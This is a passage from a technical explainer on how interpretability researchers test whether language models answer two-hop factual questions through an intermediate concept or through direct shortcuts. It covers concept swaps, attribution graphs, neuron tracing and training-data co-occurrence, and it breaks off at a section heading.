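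The choice of pairs affects the result. If the base is Dallas and the source is Houston, the program outputs "Austin" before and after the replacement, so an intervention with no effect would count as a success. If 20% of the pairs shared a state and the network answered every unaltered question correctly, such an intervention would score 20%. Same-state pairs are useful for checking that patching preserves answers that should stay the same, but their results should be reported separately. Studies of concept swaps normally use only pairs with different answers and report how often the answer implied by the new concept becomes the model's top prediction.

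### A worked example

The probabilities in this table are invented. The last column gives the score of "Sacramento" minus the score of "Austin", which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

| Run | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas question, clean | 0.80 | 0.01 | −4.38 |
| Dallas question, Texas swapped for California | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
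| Oakland question, clean | 0.01 | 0.81 | 4.39 |

The indirect effect is the difference between the first two rows, which differ only in the intermediate concept, 0.79 − (−4.38) = 5.17. The total effect is the difference between the two clean runs, 4.39 − (−4.38) = 8.77. The swap therefore reproduces 59% (5.17 / 8.77) of the effect of changing the city.

The swap does not account for the other 41%, which is the difference between the last two rows. The intermediate concept is California in both rows, but one prompt contains "Dallas" and the other "Oakland". A direct association between Dallas and Austin would produce such a gap, but so would an imperfect swap that left part of the Texas representation in place. These numbers are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

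The share also depends on whether we measure the difference in scores or in probabilities. With probabilities, the three rows become −0.79, 0.30 and 0.80. The indirect effect is then 1.09 out of a total of 1.59, so 69% of the effect follows the swap.

A success rate discards most of this information. The swap in the table counts as a success because "Sacramento" ranks first, even though "Austin" keeps a probability of 0.25. If the swap had given "Austin" 0.45 and "Sacramento" 0.40, it would have counted as a failure, despite reproducing about half of the total effect on the score scale.

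### Testing each hop separately

An early large test of two-hop reasoning examined each hop separately. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, built 45,595 prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They tested the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate concept is Stevie Wonder.

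For the first hop, they defined an internal recall score using the logit lens. At the last token of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'", they took the logarithm of the probability that the lens assigned to the first token of the singer's name:

recall(h_l) = log softmax(W_U norm(h_l))["Stevie"]

They then changed the song to "Thriller", or "the singer" to "a plagiarist", so that the phrase no longer described Stevie Wonder. If the model identifies the singer, its recall of Stevie Wonder should be higher for the original phrase than for the changed one. By chance, it would be higher half the time.

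For the second hop, they asked whether stronger recall brings the answer closer to what the model already believes about Stevie Wonder's mother. Let p₂ be the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt and p₁ its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Their consistency score is

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

where H is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one set of predictions matches another. This score does not require the model to know the right name. A model that gives the same wrong mother for both prompts can still be using its belief about Stevie Wonder.

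To connect the two scores, Yang and colleagues pushed the activation in the direction that raises recall fastest, which is the gradient of the recall score:

h_l(α) = h_l + α ∇recall(h_l)

They calculated whether consistency starts to rise as α increases from zero, and counted each rise as evidence for the second hop. By chance, consistency would again rise half the time, which they confirmed on a model with random weights. The table shows how often consistency rose at the layer where it rose most often.

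| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| First hop, relation changed | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The first hop became more frequent in larger models, but the second did not. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain an earlier finding that, as models get larger, their accuracy on single facts improves faster than their accuracy on combinations of facts. Frequencies also varied widely around the averages, depending on the type of question. When the prompt asked for the president of the country with a given national anthem, the second-hop frequency was 0.84, 0.89 and 0.82 in the three models.

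Both hops succeeded together in at most 46% of prompts on the 7B model, against 25% by chance. If the two tests were independent, their separate peaks of 0.71 and 0.64 would already give joint success in about 45% of prompts, so the joint figure adds almost no evidence for a chain beyond the separate results.

The two tests also make different changes. The first changes the prompt and shows that recall rises. The second raises recall artificially and measures the sign of a very small change in the output. Neither shows that the recall produced by the prompt changes the answer. On the 7B model, the first-hop peak falls in the last layer, too late for attention to carry the singer's name to the end of the prompt. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the path from end to end, and that they looked at one layer at a time, so their figures might underestimate how often the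 model uses both hops.

### Swapping the concept in Claude models

Swapping one intermediate concept for another tests the second hop with a single intervention, and the result is measured by the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which it completes with "8". The readout showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the spider vector for the ant vector at every token position, the top prediction became "6".

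Similar swaps worked when the intermediate concept was not a stored fact. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to end its next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. In another test, the model answered in Chinese that the opposite of "small" is "big". Swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

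The main test used 50 two-hop factual prompts. For each, Gurnee and colleagues picked a replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate concept. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's top prediction became the answer implied by the replacement. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Because the replacement was chosen at random, an arbitrary disturbance to the model would rarely produce the matching answer.

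These percentages correspond to 27, 35 and 35 successes out of 50 prompts. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 40–67% for Haiku and 56–81% for the other two, so the difference between the models may be due to chance. On all three models, swaps along Jacobian lens vectors produced the intended answer more often than swaps along logit lens or tuned lens vectors.

### Whether the new concept already contains the new answer

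Ants and the number six often occur together, so the ant vector might overlap with the vector for "6". If so, the swap would supply the new answer directly, without the model looking up how many legs an ant has, and a successful swap would not be evidence that the model reasons in steps.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concepts (spider and ant) or the answers ("8" and "6") at different depths in the model. If the concept swap worked only because it also partly swapped the answers, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%. A chain would produce this order, since the model has to identify the animal before it can look up the number of legs.

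This control is convincing for answer content along the answer's own lens vector, but it would not detect an answer stored in the ant vector in some other form. Because the result is a median, part of the effect could still have come from overlap in some trials.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a different check on the arithmetic prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", replacing each intermediate result in turn with 63. When 63 replaced 42, the model favoured 70, which is 63 + 7. When it replaced 21, the model favoured 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The inserted number was the same both times, so the different answers must come from what the model did with it afterwards. This is strong evidence that the insertion did not itself carry the final answer, although it comes from a single expression.

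They also applied the same swap to several questions. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across all the country questions, 42 of 48 swaps succeeded. This result is less decisive than the arithmetic one because the China vector could already contain traces of Beijing, Chinese and Asia, and the model might only have used the question to select among them. The prompts also named the country, so the model did not have to infer it.

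### Patching between different kinds of question

A second design makes it harder for the source prompt to supply the new answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* applies it to Gemma-2-27B on puzzles where the model must infer a rule from examples. The prompt "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence," pairs cities with their countries' capitals, so the answer is Rome. The other prompt, "Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa,", pairs cities with country telephone codes, so the answer is 1, the code for Canada.

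The researchers copied the output of selected attention heads from the second prompt into the first, at the last token. If those heads carry the country, the model should now answer Ottawa, the capital of Canada, which is not the correct answer to either prompt. If they carry a finished answer, the model should shift towards the telephone code. A direct association between Oshawa and its code would not produce Ottawa either.

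To find the heads with the greatest influence, the researchers measured

variation = (Δ_clean − Δ_patched) / Δ_clean

where Δ is the score of the original answer minus the score of the predicted new one. A value of 0 means that patching had no effect on this difference, a value of 1 means that the two answers are tied, and anything higher puts the new answer ahead. In the invented example above, the swap would have a variation of 5.17 / 4.38, or about 1.18.

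One pair of heads in layer 24 had by far the largest effect. In one set of trials, the researchers patched this pair from prompts linking universities to telephone codes into prompts linking cities to capitals. The predicted capital entered the model's top ten in at least 73% of trials and ranked first in more than 40%. Before patching, it had typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The rank is a useful addition to the score difference, which can improve just because the original answer becomes less likely.

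These heads produced similar outputs whenever the country was the same, regardless of the type of question. Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, were sensitive to whether the question was about a capital or a telephone code. This order is consistent with the model first identifying the country and then selecting the fact about it.

The effect depended heavily on the number of examples in the prompt, which was twenty for the figures above. With only two, the same heads' outputs still differed noticeably between countries, but patching them usually left the predicted capital far down the list. The country was therefore partly readable from these heads even when it had little influence on the answer. Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model that solves far fewer of the puzzles, had a weaker and noisier version of the same mechanism.

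These heads act at the last token, whereas Merin's patches changed the answer when applied at the city's token but not when applied at the last token in the layers tested. The results do not conflict, because the models, layers and prompts all differ. But they do mean that patching only one position can miss a concept that the model uses at another.

### Which part of the representation matters

A lens vector is only one way to represent a concept, and the model might rely on another. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used 90 two-hop prompts to compare lens vectors with the averaged probes described earlier. They split each probe into the best combination of up to 25 lens vectors, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of the probe's variance, and the remainder.

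| What they swapped | Prompts where the new answer came first |
|---|---|
| Lens vector of the concept's name | 60% |
| Part of the probe made of lens vectors | 61% |
| Rest of the probe | 28% |
| Rest of the probe, with lens coordinates clamped | 6% |

The small part of the probe had more than twice the effect of the large part. The share of an activation that a representation accounts for is therefore a poor guide to how much the answer depends on that representation.

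The 28% success rate had two possible explanations. The rest of the probe might affect the answer by a separate route, or later layers might use it to reconstruct the concept along the lens vectors. To test this, the researchers clamped the concept's lens coordinates, holding them at their values from the clean run at every position and layer so that later layers could not write the new concept there. Success fell to 6%, so most of the effect had passed through the lens coordinates.

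This is mediation analysis within a single concept, with the lens coordinates as the mediator. Because the clean values represent the original concept, the clamp blocks the new concept and also keeps the old one at full strength. This may make the success rate lower than it would be with a neutral value.

### What failed swaps could mean

Swaps failed on 30% of the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and on 46% for Haiku 4.5. In some of these cases, the model may have answered by direct association, without using the intermediate concept. In others, it may have used both, but the direct association had more influence on the answer. A swap can also fail even when the model relies entirely on the intermediate concept.

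A swap may fail because it is too weak. Gurnee and colleagues examined failures in the test that applied fixed swaps to different questions, across 192 trials covering countries, months, animals and numbers. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept was only weakly active before the swap. This follows from the swap formula, because a small c_s leaves little to exchange. Countries were the most active and gave the best results, while number words were the least active and failed in all 48 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101. In many of the failed trials, the new answer rose in the ranking but did not reach first place.

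The lens vector may also be a poor match for the concept, especially when the concept has a long name. When Gurnee and colleagues used concepts with names of up to four tokens, swapping lens vectors worked much less often for the longer names. Vectors built from the model's average activation just before a name appears did not have this problem. With these vectors, replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Name length cannot explain the failures on the 50 prompts, however, because every intermediate concept in them has a single-token name.

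Even when a concept has a short name, a model may represent it along more directions than the one for that name. Huang and Wang showed Qwen3-VL-8B the Canadian flag and asked for the capital. When they swapped the single vectors for "Canada" and "Australia", the model still answered "Ottawa". They then took 25 directions for each country, and those for Canada included "maple" as well as the country's name. When they replaced the activation's component along all of these directions with its value from a run on the Australian flag, the answer changed to "Canberra".

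In their larger test on flags, Huang and Wang redirected nearly every capital using five directions per country, when they chose directions by how well those directions reconstructed the activation. About eight directions based on forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half. Huang and Wang excluded the names of the capitals when choosing directions, which makes it less likely that the directions contained the answer itself. However, an intervention that copies more of another run reveals less about the country specifically. In a related test, replacing the entire activation produced the intended answer every time, as expected under any explanation of the model's reasoning.

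The second hop can also fail because the model lacks the relevant fact about the replacement. If the model cannot name the capital of California when asked directly, inserting California into the Dallas question will not produce "Sacramento". Asking the one-hop question first identifies these cases.

A failed swap is good evidence that the model didn't reason through the intermediate concept only when the original concept was strongly active, the model knows the second fact about the replacement, and a stronger or broader swap still leaves the answer unchanged. The failure rate therefore doesn't estimate how often a model relies on direct associations. A successful swap doesn't rule out a direct association either, because one may have contributed to the original answer until the swap overpowered it.

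## Tracing the chain and the direct route through the model

A swap can succeed even when the model also uses a direct association, so it can miss that route. An attribution graph can show both routes. The graph is a diagram of one forward pass on one prompt. Each node is a piece of the model's internal activity, and each edge estimates how much one piece affects another. A chain appears as a path from Dallas to Austin through Texas, and a direct association appears as a path that bypasses Texas.

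### Building the graph

The neurons in the MLP layers would be the obvious nodes, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a path through them is hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs with a trained substitute, a cross-layer transcoder. It is made of features, which are artificial neurons that ideally each respond to one recognisable concept. The features at layer l read the residual stream x_l and take the values

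a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

where JumpReLU keeps any value above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. A feature can write to its own layer and to every later one, so the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer l adds up contributions from all layers k up to l:

ŷ_l = Σ W_dec,k→l a_k

Training rewards accurate estimates and penalises having many features active at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token on average.

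When the replacement runs on its own, its outputs diverge from the model's. In a small 18-layer research model, the best transcoder gave the same top prediction as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each position reads from every other) and the rescaling factors at their values from the original model's forward pass. The corrected version reproduces the model's scores exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the input used to compute the corrections.

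Once these quantities are fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A_s→t = a_s w_s→t

where a_s is the source's activation and w_s→t is the strength of the connection, added up over all routes from s to t that pass through no other feature. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each remaining feature, label it, and group related features into supernodes, such as "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

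Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show what information moved between positions, but not why the model moved it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer to a feature active on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. Similarly, if a model used Texas only to decide which position to attend to, the graph would miss that use. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns.

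Error nodes cause a different problem. A path traced back from the answer stops at them because they have no incoming edges. When a model refused an obfuscated request to write malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led to the refusal.

### Comparing the path through Texas with the edge that skips it

This small graph is invented. The last column divides each edge weight by the total weight entering the same target.

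| From | To | Edge weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 6 | 0.75 |
| Error node | Texas | 2 | 0.25 |
| Texas | "Austin" | 5 | 0.50 |
| "Capital" | "Austin" | 3 | 0.30 |
| Dallas | "Austin" | 2 | 0.20 |

The weight of a path is the product of the shares along it:

- **Dallas → Texas → "Austin"**: 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375
- **Dallas → "Austin"**: 0.20

Of the total influence that Dallas has on the answer, 0.575, about 65% passes through Texas.

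Multiplying the raw weights would give 6 × 5 = 30, which is far too much. The edge of 5 from Texas to "Austin" already reflects all the input that activated Texas, which totals 8. Dallas supplied 6 of those 8, so it accounts for 6/8 of the 5 points, or 3.75, while the direct edge contributes 2. This is the same ratio as 0.375 to 0.20.

The error node contributes another 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 through Texas, but nobody can tell where that influence came from. If it came from Dallas through something the transcoder missed, the chain's share of Dallas's influence would rise from 65% to 71%.

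Real graphs contain many paths between any two nodes. If A is the matrix of shares, the total over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

To find the influence that bypasses Texas, a researcher can delete the Texas nodes, leave the other shares unchanged, and recalculate B. In the invented graph, the influence of Dallas would fall from 0.575 to 0.20.

Path weights have no sign, because Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge before calculating the shares. A feature that lowers the score of "Austin" can therefore appear as influential as one that raises it. The weights also do not predict exactly what would happen if a researcher removed a node. If the Texas feature had a threshold of 3, for example, removing Dallas would cut the feature's input from 8 to 2 and switch it off. "Austin" would then lose all 5 points from Texas and the 2 directly from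 Dallas, a total of 7 rather than the 5.75 that the path weights imply.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues built a graph of this kind for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group of features, labelled "say a capital", that make the model name a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features together promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that did not pass through Texas.

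Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and a later group labelled "say Austin", but had little effect on "say a capital". The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

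These results support the idea that the model works out the state and the request for a capital separately, then combines them. They provide less evidence about the shortcut, because inhibiting Dallas disrupts both the chain and the shortcut.

Swapping the state features separates the two routes better. Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found the California features there. In the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still named Dallas, so the path from state to capital could override the shortcut. This doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes, because injected features often need to be much stronger than usual to change an answer.

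Swapping in other places also changed the answer, but features for places other than US states had to be injected more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism active in this prompt. If so, the second hop may be partly specialised for states, rather than a general procedure for finding any place's capital.

The Dallas prompt is also a selected case. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in the successful cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The study is good evidence that a chain and a shortcut can operate in the same forward pass, but it does not show how often they do.

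### Paths that exist only in the replacement

The corrected replacement gives the same output as the model but may compute it by different steps. Lindsey and colleagues warn that some multi-step paths in a graph may not exist in the model, a problem they call mechanistic unfaithfulness.

Intervention experiments can detect this, but they confirm some predictions almost automatically. When Ameisen and colleagues change a feature, they hold the attention patterns fixed and prevent the MLPs in a chosen range of layers from reacting. Within that range, the change reaches the next feature through the same fixed connections they used to calculate the graph's edge between the two features. If the graph has a strong edge from Dallas to Texas, inhibiting Dallas is almost certain to weaken Texas. Whether "say Austin" weakens and whether the model's answer changes are more informative results, because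 the MLPs after that range are free to react. The researchers also usually try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the problem in two ways. First, they removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means a perfect match in order. Second, they made the same changes in the replacement and the model. One layer later, the two shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Paths that span many layers are therefore less trustworthy than paths that span a few.

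The transcoder can also hide steps that the model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues compared it with a simpler transcoder whose features each write to only one layer. In the simpler version, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version showed none of this interaction, because a single feature can write to all later layers at once. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the interaction also happens in the model, the graph misrepresents how the model gets from the city to the country.

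### Tracing single neurons

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for building attribution graphs of open models. Other researchers then looked for the same circuit in other models, some without using a transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced the original MLP neurons of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 questions about state capitals. Using the original neurons avoids reconstruction errors, though the method still treats attention patterns as fixed when it calculates influence.

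They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation v by its effect on m, the summed scores of the five most likely next tokens:

score = v · ∂m/∂v

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of m. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the model and the units of analysis are different.

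They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, which contained only two neurons, made the model name the capitals of other states. This is the strongest evidence in the study that Llama uses the state to find the capital.

The "Dallas" label is less well supported. One of its two neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. Part of the path may therefore run through a general representation of Texan places. That is close to the rival intermediate concept considered earlier, a group of large Texan cities. The circuit also looks tidy partly because the researchers selected neurons with clear descriptions and left out the other 234.

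In a further test on all 50 questions, Arora and colleagues rescaled a single neuron from the "say a capital" group. In most cases, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". They interpret this as evidence that the model maps states to capitals internally. The result shows that the state was available to become the answer, but a model that represented Texas only as a by-product might behave the same way.

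### Labelling graphs automatically

Annotating one graph by hand can take an hour or two, which makes it hard to study many questions. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the work for the same 50 questions. Their system records which input words drive each neuron and which output words the neuron promotes, clusters neurons with similar records, and uses language models to describe the clusters. For the Dallas question, they set one cluster at a time to zero.

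| Cluster removed | Result |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" 96.5% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" 52.7%, "Oklahoma" 22.1% |
| "Capital city first token" | "Texas" 93.4% |
| "Not southern capitals" | "Austin" 98.4% |

"Oklahoma" is less odd than it looks because it is also the first word of Oklahoma City, the state's capital. "Austin" kept more than half of its probability after the "Dallas Texas" cluster was removed. This could be due to a direct association or to Texas neurons that the system had placed in other clusters. Because this cluster combines the city with the state, removing it cannot show which of the two the answer depended on.

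Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method. They gave GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of the features in each graph and asked it to sort the features into groups. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B with 100 two-hop questions about capitals, 50 with a US state as the intermediate concept and 50 with a country. The method found a group for the intermediate concept in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, the relevant features were present but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them. In the third, the pruned graph contained no such features.

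Setting the intermediate group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the group's strength raised it. The same happened on questions that Gemma had answered incorrectly. Gemma had represented the right state or country for those questions, which made the right capital more likely, but not enough to produce the correct answer, so its mistakes were not simply failures of the first hop.

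The figure of 97 needs some caution because GPT-5 mini saw the question and Gemma's top three predictions, so it could have worked out which state to expect. However, Patel and colleagues told it to name groups only from the feature descriptions, and the steering results provide a separate check. Some groups also represented places that belong to no plausible chain, so a group's presence in a graph does not show that it is a step in the solution. For example, the graph for Wilmington, which should lead through Delaware to Dover, included groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey.

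The choice of units also matters. When Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemma's raw neurons, GPT-5 mini placed only 21.6% of them in groups, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For the question about Burlington, the Vermont group appeared with features but not with neurons.

Success on capitals also does not carry over to other tasks. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the names referred to digits or symbols in the question. The groups still scored well on a standard test of interpretability, so a group can have an accurate label and reveal almost nothing about how the model reached its answer. In that test, a language model was given a group's description and picked the feature that belonged to it from ten options 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

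### Swaps across the US states

Swapping concepts between graphs is a more demanding test of the labels. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, made such swaps between all 50 states in Gemma-2-2B. To label a feature, they measured its activity on several short prompts about related concepts. One feature was active on "is" in the Dallas prompt and seemed to represent that word. On the other prompts, it was active on various words just before "capital", so they labelled it as promoting "capital".

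For the Dallas graph, this procedure put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, which together carried 53% of the influence from the input words to the answer. A published version of the graph, annotated by hand, used 21 features that carried 30%. In both versions, much of the influence passes through unlabeled features, so neither gives a complete comparison of the chain with the shortcut.

In each swap, Birardi and Paulo suppressed features from the original state's graph and amplified the corresponding features from the new state's graph. They let the attention patterns respond, which makes a success more convincing than it would be with attention fixed. They compared their groups with the hand-picked features, with random features from the same layers, and with the most influential features in the graph. The hand-picked features were available only for Dallas, so that comparison covers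 only swaps intended to produce "Austin".

| Features used | Swaps to "Austin" from 49 other states | All 2,450 pairs of states |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 72.8% |
| Hand-picked groups | 38 | Not tested |
| Most influential features | 6 | 4.2% |
| Random features | 0 | 0.7% |

The automatic labels did about as well as the human ones. The most influential features did badly, even when they carried more total influence than the labelled groups. This is probably because many of them help with any question about a capital and do not distinguish one state from another.

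However, Birardi and Paulo counted a pair toward the 72.8% if any swap worked, whether of the features for the city, the state, the capital, or any combination of the three. Amplifying the features for Austin supplies the answer directly, and amplifying those for Dallas could activate the shortcut as well as the chain. Only swapping the state features alone tests the second hop. The overall figure is therefore good evidence that the labels identify the right features, but much weaker evidence that the model reasons through the state.

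The same procedure worked less consistently on other two-hop questions. It succeeded on 77.8% of pairs when the question asked for the author of a book containing a given character, 41.7% for the founder of the company behind a product, and 18.9% for the first name of a painter. In three of the four sets of questions, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, although they rarely produced the intended new one. The loss of "Austin" after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the intervention removed Texas, unless the answer also changes to "Sacramento", which is much less likely to happen by accident.

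## Direct associations between question and answer

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some of the influence of "Dallas" on the answer "Austin" took a route that bypassed the concept of Texas. The attribution graph does not show how the model learned that route, or how often other questions have a similar one.

### Kinds of shortcut

A factual shortcut is a direct association between a question and its answer that a model learned from its training text. Answering a two-hop question step by step means computing r₂(r₁(s)), where s is the subject and r₁ and r₂ are the relations, as in capital(state(Dallas)). A route from question to answer is a shortcut if changing the value of r₁(s) would not change its output. Shortcuts differ in how much of the question they use.

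| Kind | What the answer depends on | How it would produce "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Joint appearance | Subject only | "Austin" often appears near "Dallas" in training text |
| Guess from the relation | Wording of the relation only | "Austin" often follows "the capital of the state" |
| Most common answer | Type of answer only | "Austin" is the state capital the model has seen most often |
| Composed relation | Subject and both relations | The model has stored "Austin" as the state capital for Dallas |

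Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, drew similar distinctions for single facts. When a model completes "Barack Obama was born in", it might name the place that appears most often with "Barack Obama" in the training data, regardless of how the two are related. It might name the place that most often follows "was born in", regardless of the person. Or it might have memorised a sentence that states the answer, and could then fail on a paraphrase.

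The composed relation is the kind of direct association specific to multi-hop questions. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) writes it as r_mul = r₁ → r₂, so that the whole chain becomes one stored fact, (s, r_mul, answer). It is the hardest kind to detect because, as with a chain, the answer depends on every part of the question. A model may also answer directly without a stored fact, if the way it arranges entities in its activations lets it compute the answer without the intermediate concept.

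### Deleting part of the question

If a model gives the right answer without seeing part of the question, it may not need that part. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, applied this test to 82,020 two-hop prompts. One was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate concept is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They also gave models "The spouse of the performer is", which omits the song, and "The spouse of Imagine is", which omits "the performer of". If a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either fragment, they discarded the prompt for that model. Across six models, this removed 10–14% of the prompts.

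This share is out of all 82,020 prompts, including many that a model cannot answer even when given the full prompt. Those prompts will rarely fail the test, so shortcuts could account for a much higher share of the correct answers.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) used a variant to detect guesses. One question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer, the United States, is a reasonable guess for many questions about a country. They made one version of the question that replaced her name with "the person" and another that left out the birth altogether. If a model answered "the United States" to the full question and to either altered version, they excluded the question.

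Deleting the subject is a fairly clean test, because the model then has no starting point for a chain of reasoning steps. Deleting the relation is less clean, because a model given "The spouse of Imagine is" could still retrieve John Lennon from the title and then his wife. A correct answer therefore does not establish a direct link between the song and Yoko Ono. The tests also miss composed relations, because these need both the subject and the relation. To address direct links between subject and answer, Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a dataset from subject-answer pairs that never appeared together in a large collection of training text.

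### Counting joint appearances

Ju and colleagues asked how often such links could have formed. They took 3,000 questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark for models with edited facts, split equally between two, three and four hops. They counted how often each question's first subject and final answer appeared together in Wikipedia and in a 10-billion-token sample of Dolma, a public collection of training text. More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once, and some over 10,000 times.

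For example, one question is about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, whom the dataset lists as Jack Dorsey. Its subject, "Twitter", and its answer, "United States of America", appeared together 35,435 times in Wikipedia. Another question is about the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country. Its subject, "Jerry Rivers", and its answer, "Donald Trump", never appeared together in either collection.

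Yang, Kassner and colleagues found joint appearances in Dolma for 85.3% of the questions in an earlier dataset, Compositional Celebrities. The share depended heavily on what the question asked for. It was 100% for the capital of a person's country, but 20.5% for the country's name in Urdu.

These counts show only where a model had an opportunity to learn a shortcut. It may have learned nothing from a single joint appearance, and many texts that mention Twitter and the United States don't mention the chief executive. Well-known entities also appear in more text, so a model has probably learned the separate hops better for them too. If it answers more questions correctly when the pair is common, the cause could be a shortcut or better knowledge of the separate hops.

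The cleanest solution would be to retrain the model on text with different counts, which is usually too expensive. Elazar and colleagues instead estimated the effect from existing data, with the formula

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_c P(Y | X, c) P(c)

Here X is the training statistic, Y is the model's prediction, and c stands for other factors that could influence both. The formula compares cases that have the same c, then averages the results, weighting each value of c by how common it is. Elazar and colleagues found that joint appearance affected predictions in the 32 models they studied. The accuracy of the estimate depends on their assumptions about which factors belong in c, and the estimate covers only single facts. Still, the finding makes it more plausible that joint appearance also influences multi-hop answers.

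### Neuron overlap

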